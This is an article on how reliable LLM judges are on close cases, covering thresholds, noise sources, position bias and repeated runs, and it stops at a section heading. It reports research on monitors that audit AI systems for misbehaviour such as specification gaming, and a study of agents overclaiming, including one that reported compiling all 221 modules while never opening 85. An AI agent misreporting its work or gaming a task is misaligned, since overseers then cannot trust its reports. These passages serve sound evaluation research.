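# How reliable LLM judges are on borderline cases, and what panels of judges change

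## What LLM judges do, and what makes a case borderline

An LLM judge is a large language model that gives a verdict or score on a piece of work, such as a chatbot's reply, a mathematical proof, a student's essay or the record of what another AI system did. Developers use LLM judges when no simple program can check the work and human markers would be too expensive or too slow. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice and made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Their strongest judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

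An agreement rate of that kind averages over clear cases, which almost any competent grader gets right, and close cases, where the verdict could go either way. Judges behave so differently on the two that the average doesn't describe their behavior on either.

### An exam answer with one citation missing

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models mark the same 15 essay answers. Each marker had the same question, grading regulation, official answer and candidate's essay. One question asked whether a company could demand payment from another for refrigerators, which depended on the authority of directors and on good faith. Item C1, an answer to this question, reached the right conclusion and discussed good faith. But it never named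 Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the official answer.

The examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 marks out of 10. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6. All six noticed the same omission but disagreed about how many marks to deduct for it. The regulation allots 0–1 to a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7–8 to a correct answer with good reasoning, but it has no rule for a correct answer that leaves out a decisive citation. The examiner who gave 1 thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while the other two considered it a flaw in good reasoning.

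A checklist would reduce the dispute to one criterion, such as "the answer identifies the good-faith exception". The essay contains the idea but not the section number, so a marker who can only write "met" or "not met" has to choose between them.

### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

That checklist question is the simplest format for a judge, which only has to accept or reject. A judge that answers this way is called a verifier. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, uses this format. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), the model GPT-4.1 grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote.

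In a second format, the judge gives a score. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models mark competition proofs from 0 to 7. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and forbids any explanation. Scores allow partial credit, but judges can give too much or too little of it. *RefGrader* (2025) argues that accepting or rejecting a proof is conceptually simpler than awarding it a fair share of the marks, and the single-turn grader tested there was too generous to weak and half-correct proofs. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) was sometimes too harsh. When a proof skipped a trivial step, the grader could treat everything that followed as unproven and deduct most of the marks, where human graders would have given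 high partial credit.

In the remaining format, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that such comparisons are central to collecting preferences, while grading and educational feedback need absolute scores. Zheng and colleagues point out that comparisons scale poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, and that separate scores can miss a subtle difference between two answers. A comparison can also be easy when an absolute judgment is hard. For example, a judge could firmly prefer Item C1 to a muddled essay without deciding whether C1 deserves to pass.

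Judges that use the same format can be given different material to read. Ospanov and colleagues ran their verifiers in a "full" setting, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and in a "blind" setting, with only the problem and the candidate's proof. *CompassVerifier* (2025) makes a related distinction between objective judging, which checks an answer against a known correct one, and subjective judging, which has no such answer.

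Judges also differ in how they produce a verdict. A generative judge writes out reasoning or an explanation along with its verdict. A discriminative verifier returns only a number, in one pass. Developers commonly build one by adding a layer on top of a language model and training it on labelled examples to output a single score (*CodeJudgeBench*, 2025). A newer variety, the decision model, accepts any question with a fixed list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against generative judges on the same criteria.

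### Thresholds, margins and the two kinds of error

The decision threshold is the score at which a verdict changes from reject to accept, or from one answer to the other. The margin is the distance between a case's score and that threshold. Suppose an exam board accepts every answer with at least 5 marks out of 10. Item C1 then has a margin of half a mark for Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, and one mark for Gemini. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, based its score almost entirely on the final answer and gave C1 8 marks, a margin of three.

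The same margin can be less reliable from one judge than from another. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues reran three judges on all 15 answers, Claude's scores hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 Pro's had an average standard deviation of 0.39 points, enough to put a half-point margin in doubt.

A decision model's output shows the margin directly. Rao and Callison-Burch set the threshold for the probability of "yes" at 0.5 and compute confidence as twice the distance from that threshold. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both mean "accept", with confidences of 0.10 and 0.90. A generative judge that writes "met" gives no such number, so an observer has to infer the margin, for example from how often the verdict changes on a rerun.

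To measure a judge's errors, evaluators compare its verdicts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These labels may come from a proof, a test or human raters. A judge makes a false accept when it passes a case labeled bad, and a false reject when it fails a case labeled good. The counts below are from an invented example in which a judge has marked 1,000 answers.

| | Good by the reference label | Bad by the reference label |
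|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 760 | 30 (false accepts) |
| Judge rejects | 40 (false rejects) | 170 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

The false accept rate is the share of bad cases that the judge accepts, here 30/200, or 15%. The false reject rate is the share of good cases that it rejects, here 40/800, or 5%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas under the names miss rate and false alarm rate. Overall accuracy here is 93%, which sounds better than it is, because a judge that accepted everything would reach 80%.

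Raising the threshold for acceptance reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Judges have different built-in thresholds. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) found this in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, where four models looked for faulty steps in household task plans. DeepSeek-R1 caught 68% of the faults and raised no false alarms. GPT o4-mini caught 80%, and 93% of its objections were right. The two models may also differ in skill, but two judges of similar skill would produce this pattern if one were more cautious about raising objections. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats the cutoff as a policy decision, in which someone has to choose how likely a rater must be to call a comment toxic before the system labels it toxic.

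The reference label is itself a measurement, and experts don't always agree on it. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the mark by a set number of points. Two expert annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the resulting proofs and came within one point of each other on 85%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree more than these two did, a label pooled from their votes can make a judge look as good as a human.

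### Close for the judge, or disputed among people

Studies often shift between two meanings of "borderline." A case may be borderline because a particular judge scores it near that judge's threshold, or because informed people disagree about it.

Three qualified examiners disagreed widely on item C1, giving it 1, 7 and 8, but GPT-5.4 Mini's mark was three points from the cut. In the same study, the examiners all passed item C10, giving it 6, 6 and 7, but two models' marks were close to the cut. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 4, one point below the cut, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 6, one point above.

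How often people disagree depends on the field and on the instructions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, who mostly worked in pairs, and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases. The physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about those in between. The method itself produces part of that pattern, because the study measured a reply's quality from the same votes. Its finding about the cause of disagreement is less circular. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, practically the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Many cases that look medically difficult may therefore be missing information.

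Proofs appear to produce fewer borderline cases. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders marked proofs as correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. This figure measures the graders' own doubt rather than disagreement between them, so it is not directly comparable with the physicians' figure. But the graders' instructions also specified which omissions a correct proof may contain, which the Thai regulation leaves open.

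An LLM judge can also disagree with people on cases that neither finds close. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports one subproblem on which graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but each group agreed with the LLM only 33% of the time. The LLM often found real mistakes, but it applied a stricter threshold than the assistants did, grading those mistakes more harshly and requiring steps that the course allowed students to skip.

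The two problems need different remedies. More votes can steady the result from a judge whose verdicts vary, but they can't settle whether the Thai regulation was meant to punish a missing citation. The Bar Council would have to clarify that. Agreement among models can even be misleading in such a case. Of the 26 models, 22 marked C1 and two similar answers in or near the lenient examiners' range, and none consistently reproduced the strict reading, though the regulation permits it.

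Guerdan and colleagues call rating tasks indeterminate when many items have more than one reasonable rating. They suggest letting raters select every answer they would accept, or adding a "maybe" option, because a forced choice doesn't record that more than one rating was reasonable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects more broadly that forced verdicts lead the model to make a value judgement that isn't in the rubric, while the result looks like a plain application of the rubric.

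### Where close cases decide the outcome

Benchmarks are the most visible use of judges. A judge that is unreliable on close calls will still correctly rank two models of very different quality, but similar models produce similar answers, so their order depends on comparisons that could go either way. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran identical comparisons and found that verdicts flipped on just those items. For the study's main judge, the flips largely cancelled out and the set of top models stayed the same in all ten runs, though adjacent models in the middle of the ranking could swap places. Some designers now include close cases on purpose. The test data in *Autorubric* (2026) include answers that are right except for one subtle error, and advice that is sound but meant for the wrong jurisdiction.

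Verdicts are also used as rewards in training, where the model can pick up a judge's habits. Many training methods compare several attempts at one task and learn from the differences in reward. If every attempt clearly passes, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing, so close cases can supply much of the signal and much of the noise. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges were stricter than human experts about whether a research plan met its criteria, probably because they read partly met criteria differently. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined judges that check whether a source supports a claim, including 378 cases where six judges had disagreed and a person had settled the label. On factual support, individual judges agreed with the person between 43% and 67% of the time in these cases. Some low figures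 are guaranteed when cases are selected for disagreement, but these are the cases where the choice of judge changes the reward.

Auditors use judges to look for misbehaviour in other AI systems. A false accept lets misbehaviour through, and false rejects leave human reviewers with many harmless cases to check. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. One of their categories is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole in a task instead of doing it. They counted a response as gaming only when two experts agreed, which gives clear labels but leaves out conduct that auditors themselves would disagree about.

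## Why verdicts become unstable near the decision threshold

A model with three terms accounts for much of the difference between clear and close cases. The true margin, d, is how far above the threshold a perfect judge would score the case, and it is negative if the case deserves to fail. The bias, b, stays the same every time the judge gets the same prompt. The noise changes from run to run, averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. The judge accepts if

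d + b + noise > 0

and rejects otherwise. In a comparison, d is the amount by which answer A is better than answer B, and a positive sum means a verdict for A.

Suppose the judge has no bias and its noise follows a normal distribution. The verdict is then wrong only when noise pushes the score across the threshold. This happens with probability p = Φ(−|d|/s), where d is the distance from the case's true score to the threshold, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Two runs on the same case disagree with probability 2p(1−p).

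| Margin divided by noise, \|d\|/s | Chance of the minority verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.4 Pro passed the Thai exam answer C1 by half a mark, which is about 1.3 times the average standard deviation of its marks. If its average mark for C1 is also half a mark above the threshold, and its marks for C1 vary by a typical amount, it would fail the answer in roughly one run in ten.

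When the judge is biased, its scores center on d + b instead of d. If an answer deserves to pass by 0.5 points and the judge is one point too harsh, the answer's average score is 0.5 points below the threshold. The judge then wrongly rejects the answer in 84% of runs when the noise is 0.5, and in 98% when the noise is 0.25. Whenever an opposing bias is larger than the margin, the usual verdict is wrong, and reducing the noise makes the judge reach it more often. Someone who sees the same verdict ten times in a row learns that d + b is large compared with s, but not whether it has the right sign.

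### What changes between identical runs

A generative judge writes its reasoning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An early draw can affect everything after it. For C1, a judge that begins with the missing section number may give a different mark from one that begins with the correct discussion of good faith. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this source of noise by making the model take the most probable token every time. Decision models don't have this noise because they write no text.

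Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a graphics processor returns exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication, so rounding alone doesn't make a calculation random. Results vary because servers process several users' requests together in batches, and their software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch size. A request can therefore get slightly different arithmetic at a busy hour than at a quiet one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies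 varying batch sizes as the largest source of non-determinism.

These differences change which token ranks first only where the top two are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text both by itself and in a batch of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens' scores differed by less than 0.05. Repeating the unbatched runs changed nothing. When they compared number formats, they counted 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in the more precise float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

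Even a rate of 0.19% per step can change much of a long output, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. When the same researchers had a model write solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the single and the batched run. Ayyagari notes that longer reasoning gives numerical differences more steps over which to compound. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, varied with processor type, processor count and batch size. Across 12 combinations of these, the standard deviation was up to 9%, or about three answers, in bfloat16 and almost zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

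Expert routing may amplify small differences. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap one for the other. *Variational Routing* (2026) added slight random noise to the inputs of one such model and compared its choice of experts with and without the noise. The overlap, measured as shared experts divided by all experts chosen in either run, fell to 0.53. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also found that routers were sensitive to noise, in some layers much more than others. Both studies added the noise on purpose and neither tested judges, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it changes a verdict.

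Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's method for doing this gave identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version by the SGLang team cut the loss to about 34%. Fixing the random seed is no substitute because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random draws but leaves the numerical differences in place.

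### What stays fixed

The wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and irrelevant details in the answers stay the same on every rerun, so their effects are part of the bias b. An evaluator can turn some of this bias into noise by varying the prompt. For example, if the evaluator shuffles the two answers on each call, a preference for whichever answer comes first shows up as disagreement between runs. Averaging over equal numbers of runs in each order cancels that preference.

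Swapping the answers also gives a direct measure of position bias. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) scored verdicts from −2 (second answer much better) to +2 (first answer much better). Suppose a judge prefers one answer by q and the first position by b. Its average verdict is q + b when that answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second, so half the sum of the two is b, the position bias. When b is larger in magnitude than q, the same position wins in both orders. The bias was −0.33 for two of their judges, which leaned toward the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which leaned toward the first. When comparing an answer with itself, the first two judges called a tie at least 95.8% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time.

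Noise alone can't explain some published rates at which judges reverse their verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. If a judge picks its preferred answer with the same probability p in each order, and the two choices are independent, its verdicts differ with probability 2p(1−p), which never exceeds 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma model reversed on 78.8% of pairs and a Yi model on 53.4%, so position must have influenced both. Llama and Qwen models reversed on 47.3% and 42.1%, respectively, which either noise or a milder position bias could produce.

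Reversals are also a sign of a close case. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference label on 60–69% of pairs whose verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47–51% of pairs whose verdict changed, which is no better than guessing.

| Source | Same prompt sent again | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled reasoning | Varies | Temperature zero, or averaging over runs |
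| Rounding and batching, possibly amplified by expert routing | Varies with server load | Fixed order of addition, or 32-bit arithmetic |
| Wording and layout of the prompt | Fixed | Averaging over several wordings, in part |
| Order of the answers | Fixed | Judging in both orders |
| Irrelevant cues in or around the answers | Fixed | Deleting the cue, where possible |

### How cues tip close verdicts

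In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight decision models and seven LLM judges for fixed effects of this kind. Two of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, and the other five, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, date from 2026. Each case was a question with two answers, one known to be better. The researchers altered one thing at a time, such as swapping the answers, padding one, rewriting it in an angry tone, adding an invented citation, or inserting a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Twelve tests produced 13,251 altered prompts from 972 originals.

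A verdict that changes after such an alteration might have changed anyway. The researchers therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the alteration. They call the difference the excess. Suppose a cue alone would change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance alone would change 10. About two of the 20 would change back by chance, and about eight of the other 80 would change, so about 26 would differ from the original. Subtracting 10 leaves an excess of 16, below the true 20. If chance changes verdicts equally often on altered and repeated prompts, the method can understate a cue's effect but doesn't overstate it. The researchers counted a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess was above five verdicts in 100.

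Measured by raw changes, the median decision model looked steadier than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests. After the correction, it looked steadier in only three, because much of the LLM judges' apparent bias was noise.

Every decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and one was biased in eight. All eight models reacted to emotional tone and to the order of the answers. A claimed majority swayed five of them. By this standard, none of the 2026 LLM judges was biased by order or claimed majorities, though they did react to tone.

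Cues were more likely to change verdicts that the decision models gave with a lower probability. Outside two exceptional tests, cues flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In a statistical model of all the flips except those in a test where the verdict should change, each further 0.1 of margin (the probability's distance from 0.5) halved the odds of a flip. Other things equal, the odds were about a twentieth as high for a verdict at 0.95 as for one at 0.55. The three-term model predicts this pattern, since a cue that adds a modest amount to the score can reverse only cases already near the threshold.

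The exceptions were an emotional tone, which flipped about half of the verdicts given with a probability above 0.9, and a citation on the better answer, which flipped 14% of them. An emotional rewrite of the better answer cut the median decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the median 2026 LLM judge's from 97% to 30%. An invented citation on the better answer cut the decision models' accuracy from 66% to 41%. With the citation on the worse answer, their accuracy rose to 81%, but only because the models marked down whichever answer had the citation.

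Some of this may not be bias. A judge may be right to distrust an invented citation, and the study didn't test real ones. In the tone test, both answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, so rewriting it to sound angry or fearful may have made it less clear. Human ratings of the rewritten answers would settle the question, but the study has none.

Whether a verdict flipped depended heavily on the prompt. The prompts that flipped decision models were largely the same ones that flipped the 2026 LLM judges, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' estimated prompt effects. On 19–24% of prompts, claimed majorities, order, tone and citations on the worse answer also each moved the median decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. A developer who uses the probability as a training reward would pass that shift on to the model being trained.

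Models that gave consistent verdicts could still be biased. On the 439 cases drawn from preference data, six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, compared with 91–98% for the 2026 LLM judges. One of the six, Clef Flash, repeated every verdict but changed 9.4% of them when the researchers moved the same text into separate fields. Setting the temperature to zero didn't guarantee consistency. Qwen3.8-27B, at temperature zero and with reasoning turned off, changed 9% of its verdicts on a repeat, while GPT-6.1 Sol at its default setting changed 2%. The researchers reached both through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, so differences in hardware may have contributed.

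The median 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much as the decision models and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation. Averaging a decision model's probabilities over both orders removes its position bias but doubles its cost. This changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Decisive comparisons between nearly equal answers

A judge may give two answers the same score and still pick the same one every time it compares them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap. The judge may be detecting a real difference too small to show in the scores, or a bias may be deciding the comparison.

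*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) focuses on differences between answers that a single score can hide. For example, a judge marking from 1 to 5 might put a probability of 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for one answer, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for another. If it reports the most probable mark, both answers get 4, although their average marks are 4.4 and 3.6. A direct comparison can detect that difference, but it returns only a winner, so a narrow preference looks the same as a wide one.

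Wang and colleagues counted how often a judge's scores for two responses conflicted with its direct comparison of them, including cases where the scores were equal but the comparison had a clear winner. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.3% of pairs conflicted. The share fell to 14.9% when they replaced the single score with a probability-weighted average on a 100-point scale.

They also looked for contradictions among comparisons. Most involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Small margins make this likely, because two gaps that are each too small to register can add up to one that is large enough. Summing the judge's probabilities over both orders reduced the share of five-answer groups with a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%, but agreement with the human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

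A finer scale helps less than its number of levels suggests. The judges that Gondara and colleagues tested used only 33–37 of the 101 possible scores on a 0–100 scale and mostly chose multiples of five. By the researchers' measure, the scale was equivalent to one with 7–10 equally used levels, compared with three or four for a five-point scale.

Bias can make a comparison look decisive even when there is no difference to find. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%. Each of those verdicts named a winner that depended on position, but this was visible only after the summaries were swapped. These rates are much higher than the position biases of the 2026 LLM judges in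 Lukassen and colleagues' test, but they come from different models and a different task, and include flips due to chance.

### Where in the network a verdict forms

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms internal values called activations. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with those from a run on a different prompt, then checked whether the verdict changed. Across 41 judges, the replacement first reliably flipped the verdict at a median depth of 58% through the network. When the researchers applied the model's own output step to each layer, the verdict became readable only at 91%. The middle layers apparently hold information that later layers can use but the output step can't yet decode. These positions are approximate because the test covered ten depths and few pairs per judge. When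 judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the verdict formed later, in the last tenth of the network.

Some of the position bias comes from a few attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off the heads most involved in the bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random.

The study also shows that a judge can pick the worse answer even when its activations contain some information about which answer is better. The researchers used pairs from the LLMBar benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Fifty judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. A small classifier trained on the judges' activations and human labels reached 84.6%. Much of that came from length, since choosing the shorter answer scored 79.9%. But after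 the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. The three-term model predicts this kind of wrong verdict when bias outweighs the margin.

The classifier's success doesn't show that the judges used this information. Its advantage mostly disappeared on benchmarks where length was a weak predictor of quality, and it had no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time. On the two benchmarks where length predicted the label best, the judges still trailed the classifier by at least 17 percentage points when their verdict was the majority of five samples.

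## Repeating the same judge

Sending a judge the same case several times measures its noise, and taking the majority verdict reduces that noise. The majority verdict improves accuracy only when the judge's most common verdict on the case is right. Most studies of repeated runs measure only how often verdicts change, because that requires no reference labels.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari collected answers from ten chatbots to the prompts of three benchmarks, then had four judges evaluate the same answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with an older reference model's answer, which was always shown first. On MT-Bench, they scored answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't finish AlpacaEval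 2.

Ten runs of one comparison form 45 pairs. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the verdicts differ, averaged over all comparisons. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss.

Gemini's flip rate was 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on about 87% of comparisons, so all the flips came from the other 13%, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

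We can learn little about Gemini itself from the 40% figure. One dissenting run is enough to put a comparison in the wavering group, and the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 20% for a 9–1 split and 56% for a 5–5 split. If every split from 9–1 to 1–9 were equally common, the average would be 41%, and all four judges were between 34% and 40%. The figure also depends on the number of runs, since the same calculation with five runs gives 50%.

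The judges differed much more in how often their verdicts flipped at all. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's flip rate was 5.2%, about 40 times Haiku's 0.13%. On AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 9.7%. Part of the gap between judges may come from the cloud service's caching, which returns a stored response to a repeated request. Ayyagari didn't turn caching off, so the true rates may be higher, and Haiku may look steady partly because the service cached more of its responses. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the service allowed, which could have raised or lowered its flip rate.

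The rankings were steadier than the individual verdicts because each model's score pools hundreds of them. Every judge kept the same model in first place in all ten runs. Lower down, when Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, the set of top three models differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in four of ten runs; their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%.

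Running the judge more times wouldn't have settled most of these close rankings. Ayyagari simulated drawing a different set of prompts and found that six of the nine pairs of neighboring models in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence. Removing the judge's noise from the simulation didn't change that count. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, similarly had GPT-4o Mini judge 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighboring models.

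### Fifty trials on close pairs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports much less stable verdicts. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1.0. The pairs were chosen to be close, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

The flip rate here is the share of trials that didn't return the most common verdict. A 30–20 split has a flip rate of 40%, although two randomly chosen trials would disagree 49% of the time. The flip rate averaged 13.6% and differed little between judges.

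Few pairs were near that average. The study split the pairs at a flip rate of 10%. The 14 pairs below that rate averaged 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. This split guarantees some gap between the averages, but the individual results also vary widely. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 11 pairs and split almost evenly on four others.

Pairs that were close for one judge were often clear for the other. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict only 27 times out of 50, while GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict. On one ethics question, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, while GPT-4.1-mini departed from its most common verdict in 38% of trials.

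The study shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so its flip rates mix order effects with noise. Shuffling also complicates the claim that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first position. That claim rests on answer A winning the majority on 21 of the 29 pairs, but A should have come first in only about half of the trials. GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it may have preferred its own answers.

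Setting the temperature to zero, with ten trials per pair, cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The verdicts on one pair still split evenly. The study attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences on the server, but if it was still shuffling the order of the answers, a judge that prefers one position could produce an even split without any such differences.

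Another test compared two prompts that asked for the same decision in different words, one of which also told the judge to think step by step. Each judge evaluated each of ten pairs 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because two sets of 20 trials on a close pair can have different majorities even with the same prompt.

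### Why the rates differ

Verdicts were much steadier in a study of AI agents' honesty. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and recorded which files they opened. In 774 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final report and the list of opened and unopened files. It decided whether the report admitted that the review was incomplete, didn't mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

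The judge assessed each of the 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 705 of them (91.1%). In 43 of the other 69, the verdicts split over whether the report had falsely claimed a complete review or only failed to mention that the review was incomplete. Agents' wording can make the two hard to tell apart. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The judge classed this as an omission. Since the study counts both omissions and false claims as misleading, these splits hardly affected its main result. Picking one of the eight verdicts at random for each case changed the share of misleading reports by less than one percentage point.

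At the other extreme, *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times on only 61.3% of cases.

These studies report different measures, so the table converts each one to the chance that two runs disagree on a randomly chosen case. The figures for GPT-4o-mini, Opus and Qwen are calculated from the published results.

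| Judge and cases | Runs per case | Chance that two runs disagree | Cases with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Arena-Hard | 10 | 0.13% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agents' reports | 8 | 3–4% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 10 | 4.9% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini, close pairs in shuffled order | 50 | about 18% | 38% |
| Qwen 3, MT-Bench | 3 | at least 26% | 61% |

The last column isn't comparable between rows, because unanimity becomes less likely with every added run. If a judge gives its less common verdict 5% of the time, three runs will all agree 86% of the time, but ten will all agree only 60% of the time. A handful of identical verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a case is clear. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but notes that five identical verdicts are still compatible with the judge giving a different verdict up to about 45% of the time.

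The closeness of the cases probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4o-mini and the judges above it in the table, although no study varied the possible causes one at a time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* selected close pairs, whereas Ayyagari compared ten models of varying strength with one older model, and Smyth and colleagues judged every incomplete review.

Temperature also affects how often repeated runs disagree. For any case, the chance that two runs disagree is at most about twice the share of runs that dissent from the majority. At temperature zero, two runs of GPT-4o-mini therefore disagreed at most about 5.6% of the time on its close pairs, which is near Gemini's rate.

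A judge's consistency also depends on the question it is asked. Smyth and colleagues had already measured which files each agent opened, so Opus only had to classify the wording of a report. GPT-4o-mini had to combine helpfulness, correctness and completeness into one preference. In *Rating Roulette*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 rated summaries consistently for coherence but not for fluency. Ayyagari's judges still differed fortyfold when given the same cases and the same question.

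### What a majority of votes does

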